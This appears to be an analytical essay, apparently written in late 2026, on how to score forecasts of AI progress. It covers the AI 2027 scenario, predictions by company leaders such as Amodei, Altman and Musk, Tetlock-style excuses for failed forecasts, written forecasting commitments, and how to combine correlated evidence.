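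The scenario has coding fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that would take 28 months, until August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. These dates assume that the rest of the scenario will unfold in the same order and at the same relative speed, and nothing graded so far tests that assumption.

The scenario's writers should also have expected a pace below 100%, since their median dates for AGI were later than the scenario's. But they graded their own work, and it would be better if someone who expects AGI to arrive late repeated the exercise.

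### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd counts three of his own five forecasts for the LEAP panel as within his stated range and two as much too slow.

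The direction of error is convincing because it agrees with the 2022 tournament and the revenue figures. The ranking is less secure because Todd chose which questions to include, and most were about benchmarks or revenue, where nearly all the surprises were upward. He also has a stake in the result, since critics accused him of believing company hype when he argued in 2025 that AGI could come soon. However, he reports his own misses in detail.

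In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected METR's time horizon to grow faster than the experts expected, so superforecasters do not always forecast the slowest progress. Perhaps they had learned from their earlier errors.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, either. In one survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

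### From short-range accuracy to AGI dates

The argument that recent scores should change our AGI forecasts needs three premises:

- The better score came from skill, and not from luck or a general lean toward fast progress.
- The same skill helps in forecasting AGI.
- The people who scored better have different AGI dates from the people who scored worse.

The argument has decent support. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that forecasting skill can last, citing research that found superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. AGI would also come from the same process as the benchmark results, so someone who keeps underestimating that process has probably forecast AGI too late.

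By mid-2026, AI had passed the FrontierMath score that the median LEAP expert forecast for 2030, in about a fifth of the expected time, though repairs to the benchmark helped. If AGI also took a fifth of the time the experts expect, their median date would move from 2050 to about 2031. But the panel gave the 2050 date in spring 2026, after seeing much of this progress, so its members evidently don't think their AGI forecast is off by the same factor.

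The argument against using benchmark forecasts to judge between the two sides is that they disagree mainly about what happens *after* AI does well on benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil could accept Lifland's benchmark forecasts and still expect AGI later, because he thinks the scores are weaker evidence of how close AGI is. Scoring those forecasts would therefore not settle their disagreement.

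The third premise also fails for the groups that researchers have compared most. AI experts beat superforecasters on the AI questions in 2022, but LEAP's experts now give a median date for AGI of 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters. A reader who switched from trusting superforecasters to trusting experts would therefore expect AGI slightly later.

There is little evidence on whether accuracy carries over to other long-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. But with only 38 questions, chance makes up much of each person's score and would hide a modest relationship. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly this success fades on other kinds.

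### How much to discount a good score

Suppose an insider and a generalist have both answered ten questions about AI benchmarks, and each result favors the insider by 2 to 1. For a reader who initially trusted them equally, multiplying the ratios gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for the insider, but she should make two corrections before using those odds to dismiss the generalist.

The first is for overlap. If every pair of questions has correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent questions that *n* of them are worth:

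$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.6 provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions. The ratio falls to about 3 to 1, which supports 75% confidence that the insider is the better forecaster of benchmarks.

She then has to allow for the chance that this skill has nothing to do with forecasting AGI. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that it carries over, and otherwise trusts the two equally, her trust in the insider's AGI forecast should be

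$$0.3\times75\%+0.7\times50\%\approx57\%$$

Both inputs are judgments, so the table shows some alternatives.

| Correlation between questions | Trust on benchmarks | Trust on AGI, 30% chance of carry-over | Trust on AGI, 60% chance of carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 65% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 61% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |

Suppose the insider gives AGI a 90% chance by 2046 and the generalist gives it 40%. A reader who trusts them equally would forecast 65%. With 57% trust in the insider, the forecast rises to 69%, whereas taking the ten results at face value would have raised it to 90%. A reader who began with only 10% trust in the insider should raise that trust to about 14%.

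In the first row, trust in the insider's AGI forecast stops at 65% if the chance of carry-over is 30%, even with ten fully independent questions. Only evidence about the carry-over itself could raise that figure, so a hundred more benchmark questions wouldn't help.

LEAP's panelists disagree a lot within each group. For example, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. If the most accurate superforecasters expect AGI ten years earlier than the rest do, that would be better evidence than any comparison between groups, because all the superforecasters had good records before they were asked about AI.

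A stricter test will come in 2030, when the next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve. They include labor force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services, which are both much closer to the disputed step than a benchmark score is. The results will show whether the people who did best on the early AI questions also did best on these, but most of the insiders' dates for AGI will have passed by then.

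## Scoring predictions by AI company leaders

Unlike panelists, who answer questions worded in advance, company leaders mostly make predictions in interviews and blog posts, with no rule for judging whether they came true. People who disagree about AI can therefore easily score the same remark differently.

### Turning a remark into a forecast

A fair score takes five steps:

1. Find the original words, including the sentences around them.
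2. Fix the deadline. Count from the day of the remark and use the end of any range.
3. Keep the hedge and turn it into a probability.
4. Choose a measurable reading before looking at the result, ideally a strict one and a generous one.
5. Record partial credit, and keep following a late prediction until it comes true.

Dario Amodei's best-known prediction about coding shows why each step matters. In March 2025, he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions.

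The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* takes the first remark to mean about a 65% chance within six months. The "may" in the second is weaker, perhaps 40%. On the Brier score, the penalty for a miss is 0.42 at 65% and 0.16 at 40%, so a critic who drops the "may" makes the second prediction look much worse than it was.

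Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. It could be the code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase, on a generous reading, or all professional code, on a strict one. Nobody chose between these readings in March 2025, so any verdict now involves some hindsight.

### The 90% prediction

Even on the generous reading, the prediction did not come true by its deadline. Redwood Research estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code, although a few teams had reached 90%. Counting single-use scripts would have brought the company's share closer to 90%.

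In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share of AI-written code at 70 to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*). Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* gave the same range for code written with Claude Code's "assistance", which is a looser measure. By May, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's article on the same report is headlined *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If the headline is right, the prediction came true at Anthropic about eight months late, or later still if the share was closer to 80%.

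The rest of the industry was well behind. The Google and survey figures below are from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), and the Microsoft and GitHub figures are from Nolan.

| Code | AI's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 30% | April 2025 |
| 1,149 professionals surveyed by Sonar, a software company | 42%, including code AI "significantly assisted" | 2025 |
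| Python functions on GitHub, US | about 29% | study published January 2026 |
| Google, new code | 50%, then 75% | autumn 2025, then April 2026 |

On the strict reading, the prediction clearly failed, and we may never learn when it comes true, because nobody measures the share of code written by AI across the whole industry. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is no longer interested in measuring his own company's share. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead.

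A year after the remark, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged it more kindly. The site had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it, but concluded that Amodei "was only wrong insofar as his remarks were too facile". That is too lenient for a forecast with a deadline, though it is reasonable about the direction of change.

### Other leaders and some skeptics

In January 2025, OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change companies' output (quoted in NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, 2025). Newport treats this as a failed prediction in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. He also recalls that OpenAI's product chief had promised an AI that would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms.

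But a prediction about the "first" agents is easy to meet, and in software they arrived roughly on time. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by December 2025, Codex, the company's coding agent, accounted for most of its average engineer's use of OpenAI products. Staff in legal, finance and recruiting reached that point around April 2026. OpenAI is unusually eager to use its own agents, so other companies probably made the shift later.

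Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. The prediction is still false in December 2026, when the best agent does worse than the freelancer on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. Musk renewed it with more confidence in 2025, saying that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

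Demis Hassabis's forecasts have been steadier. In 2025 he said AGI was "probably like 3-5 years away", which means 2028 to 2030, and his October 2026 answer of two to three years falls inside that range. His 2025 test was whether AI could invent a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, so this autumn's *proof* of the hypothesis doesn't meet it.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and now an AI investor, said in July 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely to emerge "in the next one year" (Moonshots Podcast, *moonshots ep183 eric schmidt superintelligence transcript*, 2025). OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September 2026, about two months late. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who saw this coming, and recalls that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Scoring strictly by the deadline would count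 Marcus as right and Schmidt as wrong, which is misleading because it ignores how late the result was.

Schmidt's record looks much worse if one picks a different quotation. SAN's *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year* reports his April 2025 forecast, which plainly failed. By July he was saying that only junior programmers would be replaced for now.

Marcus did better when he predicted that by the end of 2025 no AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He was right, though it is usually safe to predict that AI won't do something hard within a year. The AI researcher François Chollet suggested, with a question mark, that the AI bubble would burst in 2026. A few weeks of the year remain, and investors were still buying heavily when Anthropic went public in November.

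The last column of the table divides the time a prediction took, or has taken so far, by the time the speaker allowed.

| Prediction | Strict | Generous | When it happened | Time taken ÷ time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% of code, at Anthropic | Miss | Half credit | About May 2026 or later | 2.3 or more |
| Amodei: 90% of code, whole industry | Miss | Miss | No sign by April 2026 | 2.2 or more |
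| Altman: agents join the workforce | Miss | Hit | At OpenAI, December 2025 to April 2026 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Musk: smarter than any single human | Miss | Miss | Not yet | About 2 or more |
| Hassabis: AGI | Open | Open | Due 2028–2030 | |
| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians | Miss | Hit | September 2026 | 1.2 |
| Schmidt: most programmers replaced | Miss | Miss | Not yet | 1.7 or more |
| Marcus: at most four tasks | Hit | Hit | End of 2025 | |
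| Marcus: Schmidt's forecast is fantasy | Hit | Miss | | |
| Chollet: bubble bursts in 2026 | Open | Open | | |

### Two verdicts on the same record

AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions, had graded five of its 11 by September 2026 and judged one correct. Amodei, Altman and Musk made three of the four incorrect predictions.

The other two settled predictions provide little evidence of how accurate company leaders are. One is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Hinton's claim was about performance, but the site graded it on whether AI had displaced radiologists, whose numbers grew 17% between 2014 and 2023. The other, and the only hit, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, to which he gave a probability of only "above 16%". A tally of hits and misses counts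 that the same as a confident prediction.

Partial credit can also change the score of a short list a lot. Half credit for Amodei and Altman would double the Ledger's rate, from 20% to 40%. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, has a longer list of 69, and half credit for partial hits raises its score from 48% to 57%.

Todd, who judged leaders only slightly too optimistic, adds that a good rule would have been to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18. The Ledger's findings are compatible with this. If everything promised in six months arrives after seven to 18, a strict tally shows no hits, even though every prediction comes true within a year of its deadline. The Ledger's record is a good reason not to plan around a leader's date, but it is weak evidence for a delay of decades.

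### Selection, motive and private knowledge

AI Forecast Ledger sets out to log "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to give early dates. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges the same bias. Critics can also choose which of a leader's dates to score. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Speaking in March of that year, Amodei said with "70 or 80 percent" confidence that something very similar would arrive in two to four years. A critic using the written date could declare the prediction wrong two years earlier than a critic using the spoken one.

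Cautious predictions attract less attention when they fail. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI made more significant discoveries in mathematics in autumn 2026, more than a year earlier than OpenAI expected.

Leaders also have a commercial motive, since short timelines help them raise money. Redwood Research points out that this motive also applies to claims about the past. In October 2025 Amodei said his 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when the interviewer asked. Scorers should therefore take the outcome from an outsider or from a document that defines the measure. But a reader who has already moved leaders' dates later to match their track record has allowed for the motive, and shouldn't discount the dates again.

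The best argument for listening to leaders is that they see the next generation of models first. 80,000 Hours says they have the best view of what is coming and guesses that their predictions are too early by only a few years. This knowledge should help most with predictions about the next year or so, because models due by then are already in development. It didn't help Amodei much with his prediction about his own company's code. Redwood Research's writer had expected that prediction to fail and estimates gaining slightly over one bit when it did, which means the writer had given failure a little over twice the probability Amodei did.

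### How far to stretch a leader's date

Schmidt calls the short timelines common among AI companies the "San Francisco consensus" and thinks its dates are "off by one and a half or two times".

The table supports a factor of about two. The median of its six ratios is at least 1.8, though two of the six come from one remark. The median will rise as the unfulfilled predictions age. Averaging only the predictions that have come true would be a mistake because it would leave out the worst ones.

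As a rough judgment, a specific prediction about software or mathematics might have a 20% chance of coming true by the end of the leader's stated interval, 50% by twice the interval and 70% by three times. The remaining 30% covers longer delays and predictions that never come true. Doubling Hassabis's two to three years gives late 2030 to late 2032. Doubling the "year or two" that Amodei gave in June 2026 gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.

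Hassabis's interval would have to be multiplied by about seven to ten to reach the superforecasters' median of 2047. Leaders' predictions have not run late enough so far to justify the generalists' date, which needs support from slow diffusion or some other argument. However, most of these ratios come from narrow claims about the next year, and the prediction closest to AGI, Musk's, hasn't come true at all. For AGI, doubling a leader's interval is better treated as a minimum correction.

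### Claims due by the end of 2028

Several larger predictions will soon reach their deadlines. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction from January 2025, Nolan reports Amodei's prediction from January 2026, and Axios reports the one by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI within three years. The readings in the last column are proposals, and people on both sides should agree on these or better ones before the deadlines.

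| Claim | Deadline | Twice the interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025: AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | By end of 2028 | Evaluators can find no non-physical task at which top experts still beat the best AI |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI may do most or all software engineering from start to finish | January 2027 | January 2028 | At a leading AI company, agents take most software projects from request to release without human changes |
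| Anthropic, 2025: powerful AI | March 2027 | Early 2029 | In most of ten disciplines, blind reviewers rate AI's research as highly as Nobel laureates' |
| Schmidt, July 2025: world-class AI programmers | July 2027 | July 2029 | On week-long projects, blind judges prefer an agent's work to a top engineer's at least half the time |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Late 2030 | AI passes the performance half of LEAP's AGI definition, at any cost |
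| Amodei, June 2026: powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold | June 2028 | June 2030 | Same as for Anthropic's claim |
| Clark, May 2026: over 60% chance that AI fully trains its successor | End of 2028 | Mid-2031 | Evaluators with inside access confirm that people made no technical decisions in designing or training a frontier model |
| Legg, 2025: 50% chance of AGI | End of 2028 | 2031 | Same as for Amodei's January 2025 claim |

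OpenAI's goal of an autonomous researcher by early 2028 could reasonably be counted as met if the original researchers accept most agent-written papers in tests like that of Kirgis and colleagues. Altman has also said that AGI will probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

The January 2027 claim about software engineering is the most important one to watch in the short run. It is close to the Automated Coder milestone that the insiders' timelines depend on, and Anthropic could settle it by publishing how many of its projects were completed by agents without human help.

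## Explaining results away after the fact

When these deadlines pass, people whose predictions failed will give reasons for keeping their beliefs, and some of those reasons will be good. Readers need a test that distinguishes good reasons from excuses equally well on both sides, since generalists who thought famous mathematics problems would remain unsolved for decades also have a failed prediction to explain.

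### How experts defend a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to LeCompte's review of the same title, experts used seven defenses when a forecast failed. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Defense | How it might sound about AI |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "Contest problems never measured real mathematics" |
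| An outside shock intervened | "Governments slowed development down" |
| It almost happened | "Several teams had already got there" |
| It was right, but early | "It will happen next year" |
| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody can put a date on a breakthrough" |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn people too early than too late" |
| It was bad luck | "One failed training run set everyone back" |

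Any of these defenses can be true. Someone who gives events an 80% chance should be wrong one time in five, and then bad luck is the correct explanation. But experts used the defenses selectively. For example, they claimed near misses for themselves but did not let their rivals do the same.

Tetlock also compared how much experts changed their minds with how much Bayes' theorem prescribed. He contrasted "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, with more self-critical "foxes". After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs made 19% of the prescribed change and foxes made 59%. After a correct one, hedgehogs made 80% and foxes 60%. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, adds that hedgehogs sometimes moved in the opposite direction after a surprise.

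Suppose an expert gives her theory a 50% chance, one result favors it by 3 to 1, and the next counts against it by 3 to 1. The results cancel out, so she should end at 50%. With Tetlock's percentages, a fox would end at 49% and a hedgehog at 65%. A hedgehog who keeps seeing evenly mixed evidence can therefore become steadily more confident.

### Revisions that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a theory from a failed prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he divided a research program into a "hard core" of central claims and a set of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists adjust when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet. In 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated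 position.

Lakatos called a research program progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. In a degenerating program, the revisions only explain facts already known, or the new predictions keep failing. He put Marxism in this category. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialized society, and they explained only afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

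Lakatos counted a prediction as new only if rival theories did not also make it. Predicting that labor statistics will show little disruption in 2027 therefore does little to support the generalist view, because most insiders expect the same. Lakatos also thought that degenerating research programs could recover, so one poor revision doesn't settle a dispute.

This gives a test for AI forecasts. The first step is to check what the forecaster wrote before the result, since an explanation given in advance is not a retreat. If the explanation is new, the second step is to check whether it comes with a new prediction that could fail.

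### Whether *AI 2027* predicted 2027

In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Their earlier forecasts support this, though it sounds like an excuse. Kokotajlo had written in February 2025, two months before publication, that his median had moved to 2028, and Eli Lifland's median at publication was 2031.

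A most likely year can easily come well before the median, because forecasts of AGI have a long tail of late dates. If the time remaining follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such forecasts, then

$$T_{\text{mode}}=T_{\text{median}}\,e^{-\sigma^2}$$

Here σ is the spread of the forecast, and both times run from April 2025. If the most likely date is mid-2027, Kokotajlo's median implies about a 24% chance of AGI during 2027, and Lifland's implies about 10%. If there is no AGI by the end of 2027, that result will favor someone who thought AGI by then was impossible by only 1.6 to 1 over Kokotajlo and 1.3 to 1 over Lifland.

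The project shares the blame for the confusion. The scenario has 2027 in its title, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* concedes that the old medians were not very prominent. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median. For Kokotajlo, that comparison would make a delay of about two and a half years look like one of three and a half.

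### How the project's dates moved

The table shows each forecaster's median date for AGI, by which they mean TED-AI. The April 2026 dates are approximate because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* only that their medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
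| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (group range) | 35–65% before 2028 (group range) |

In July 2025 Lifland moved his date later after correcting the group's model and seeing METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. In April 2026 both forecasters moved their dates earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. They estimated at the time that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, and METR's November figure was about 3.6 months. The April revision therefore included a prediction that could have failed, and progress was slightly faster than predicted. The group's August model failed because it implied that the present speedup was very unlikely, but outsiders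 know this only because the group published the model and later reported the miss.

Revising a forecast in both directions is also a good sign, because someone who always revises the same way should have anticipated the next revision. But Kokotajlo's median moved later in every recorded change from February 2025 to January 2026, and the project's dates have moved earlier in every update since. This could mean the group reacts too slowly to each piece of evidence.

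It could also mean that they partly follow the mood of people around them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes the same swing among experts in general, from skepticism about short timelines in 2025 to sudden alarm in early 2026. Lifland says he has forgotten why his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly because he spent time with people who had shorter timelines. He deserves credit for admitting this, but a change made for that reason doesn't give other people a reason to change their own forecasts.

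Three of the group's other changes deserve more scrutiny:

- In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, this alone brings the date forward by about six months. He changed his standard after seeing a result, which is what insiders accuse skeptics of doing. He should now say what he will conclude if AI reaches a one-year horizon and companies still need their programmers.
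- In August Lifland and colleagues announced that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is an outside-shock defense, but a fair one for later forecasts because they announced it in advance. They can't apply it to all their earlier ones, since they admit they had been unclear and that only some of them had been making this assumption.
- Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. They wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure, since AI seems more prominent than a year ago even though the survey they used doesn't show it. They may be right, but the explanation will count for little until they name a better measure and forecast it.

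### Predictions that came true in one company

Dario Amodei narrowed his prediction about AI-written code to Anthropic, and then to many of its teams, only after the deadline. That fails the test because the narrower claim described something he said had already happened. It could have passed if he had also named a date by which other companies would reach the same share of AI-written code.

It is better to settle what a prediction means before its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did this for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by restating it in a form that could prove false. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better if the company had also predicted what would happen along the way.

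### Changed standards among generalists and skeptics

Skeptics who respond to a long 50% time horizon by asking for higher reliability are not necessarily changing their standard after the fact. Well before the latest results, skeptics and others were using an 80% standard. In his 2025 update, ryan_greenblatt thought AI was unlikely to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and that even if it did, full automation of AI research would probably not follow in time.

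A skeptic who starts asking for 99% reliability only after AI meets the 80% standard is changing her standard. She can make the change defensible by turning it into a forecast. The best models passed a 50% horizon of eight hours in early 2026. If reliability improves as METR's curve implies, models should reach 99% on tasks of that length in about mid-2028 at the current pace, or autumn 2030 at the older pace. If she thinks the last few percent are especially hard, she can predict that models will miss both dates. She would also have to find someone other than METR to measure 99% reliability.

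Some LEAP panelists predicted that AI would succeed at mathematics because proofs are easy to check. People who had forecast failure and adopted this argument afterwards are making an excuse. To pass Lakatos's test, they would have to predict where AI will remain weak. The claim that it will stall wherever a program can't check the answer already looks doubtful, given AI's rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index.

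Slow diffusion is the explanation with the best claim to having been stated in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor published it in 2025, so generalists who interpret this year's advances that way are applying a theory that already existed. But those advances don't support the theory, because slower ones would have fit it equally well. The further claim that capability itself depends on deployment is more testable, because evidence from occupations where hardly anyone uses AI could contradict it.

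### Writing the promise down

Most of these arguments would be shorter if people recorded six things before the result:

1. The observation, with a number and a deadline.
2. The source that will settle it, and what happens if that source stops publishing.
3. The probability of the observation on each view.
4. How much each person will change their mind after each outcome.
5. The excuses that neither side may use, and the few exceptions they will allow.
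6. A date by which whoever was surprised will publish a new prediction.

The promised change should be a likelihood ratio, because other evidence will arrive before the deadline and could justify a different final probability. People should also write down their probabilities before reading a vivid scenario about the outcome. Tetlock found that imagining a scenario makes it seem more likely, especially to foxes, and that adding detail strengthens the effect.

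The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study made something close to these promises, because their conditional forecasts commit them to particular changes of mind. Most of the questions run to 2030, so it is too early to say whether the participants will keep their word. But the proofs of autumn 2026 appear to have settled one crux, whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems, and the institute could ask the participants now whether they have changed their minds as much as they said they would. Until it does, Tetlock's experts are the best guide, and even the foxes among them changed their minds only about three-fifths as much as they should have.

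Public bets are another kind of commitment, but they mostly cover narrow questions, such as Gary Marcus's bet on a list of tasks and Robert Gordon's on productivity growth. *AI 2027* has a section on its site for bets and bounties, and it announced plans to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A good scenario from a generalist could be more useful than a bet because it would give the slow view dated predictions of its own.

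The two sides disagree enough to make betting attractive. Suppose an insider gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a generalist gives it 15%. The insider could pay the generalist $45 for a contract that pays $100 if one arrives by then, and each would expect to gain $30. But the loser can pay without changing her mind.

Here is a completed record for an insider who gives the fast view a 90% chance and a generalist who gives it 10%. The probabilities are the ones used earlier for the Remote Labor Index.

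| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | On December 31, 2027, the best AI agent's score on the Remote Labor Index is at least 80%, on the projects in use in December 2026 |
| Source | The index's creators, using their own evaluators. A score published only by the model's developer doesn't count. If the creators stop scoring, the record is void |
| Probability on each view | 60% on the fast view, 30% on the slow view |
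| Each person's own forecast | Insider 57%, generalist 33% |
| If it happens | Both multiply their odds on the fast view by 2. The insider goes from 90% to 95%, the generalist from 10% to 18% |
| If it doesn't | Both divide those odds by 1.75. The insider goes to 84%, the generalist to 6% |
| Excuses the insider gives up | "An unreleased model would have passed", "It will pass in a few months", "Freelance work was the wrong test" |
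| Excuses the generalist gives up | "Freelance projects were always easy", "The standard should have been 95%", "Few firms use these agents yet" |
| Exception | If outside evaluators confirm that the leading companies paused development, the deadline moves back by the length of the pause |
| Next step | By January 31, 2028, whoever gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance publishes a new prediction that could fail by the end of 2028 |

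Nobody can force either person to keep the promise, but a written record shows whether they fall short and, if they do, by how much. If the score reaches 80% and the generalist moves only from 10% to 12%, with no other evidence to justify the smaller move, she will have made about a quarter of the change she promised.

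## Combining the observations and setting dated thresholds

By the end of 2029 a reader will have a dozen or more results to weigh. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would greatly overstate the evidence, because most of the indicators rise together.

### Five results with one cause

The observations tend to move together because when models improve, agents finish longer tasks, engineers get more done and customers pay more. Benchmarks also move together. Anthropic reports that scores on a test of fixing real software bugs went from low single digits to saturation in two years, while a test of reproducing published research went from about 20% to saturation in 15 months. Epoch AI traces the acceleration on three of its metrics to reasoning models. The common cause can also be a single company. Anthropic was behind both the benchmark jump and the faster revenue growth, which *Are the last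 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered as separate signs of an acceleration, along with researchers' productivity and the price of computing power.

Suppose five results each favor the fast view by 2 to 1. If they were independent, together they would favor it by 32 to 1, and a reader who started by giving the fast view a 10% probability would move to 78%.

Now suppose that all five depend on one hidden variable, whether AI capability is growing rapidly. These numbers are illustrative. The fast view gives rapid growth an 80% chance and the slow view gives it 30%. Each result has a 90% chance if growth is rapid and a 15% chance if it isn't, and the results are otherwise unrelated. One result on its own still favors the fast view by 2 to 1 (75% against 37.5%), but for all five the ratio is

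$$\frac{0.8\times0.9^5+0.2\times0.15^5}{0.3\times0.9^5+0.7\times0.15^5}\approx2.7$$

The same reader would move only to 23%.

| Results in favor | Ratio if independent | Ratio with one hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.7 |

At most, these results can prove that growth is rapid, which has a probability of 80% under the fast view and 30% under the slow view. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, however many results there are. If the probability under the slow view were 60%, the limit would be 1.3. For the same reason, one failure among the five hardly changes the ratio. Four successes and a failure still favor the fast view by 2.6 to 1.

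Each real indicator also has some causes of its own, so the true combined ratio is between 2.7 and 32 to 1, probably much nearer 2.7. If two of the five results depended on a second, unrelated variable with the same probabilities, the combined ratio would be 6.7 to 1. A reader therefore learns more from evidence about a different cause than from another sign of the same one.

### The capability question and the conversion question

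A full analysis would use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which. The conditional trees of McCaslin and colleagues are a simplified version. For AGI dates, two questions capture most of the dispute:

- **Capability:** will a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exist by the end of 2029?
- **Conversion:** if one does, will AI be able to do nearly all non-physical work within a year or two?

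The fast view requires both a SAR and quick conversion, so its probability is the chance of a SAR multiplied by the chance of quick conversion given a SAR.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* made a similar division using one indicator. It argued that if the time horizon is growing tenfold a year, at least one of three things must be true: AI could saturate the benchmarks without becoming AGI (slow conversion), the pace is temporary (slow capability growth), or AGI will come in the late 2020s (the fast view).

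Economists disagree mostly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, which is close to the question of conversion. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public how likely each was and how the economy would perform in it. Among economists, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1% of the variance in forecasts of growth to 2030, while disagreement about AI progress accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

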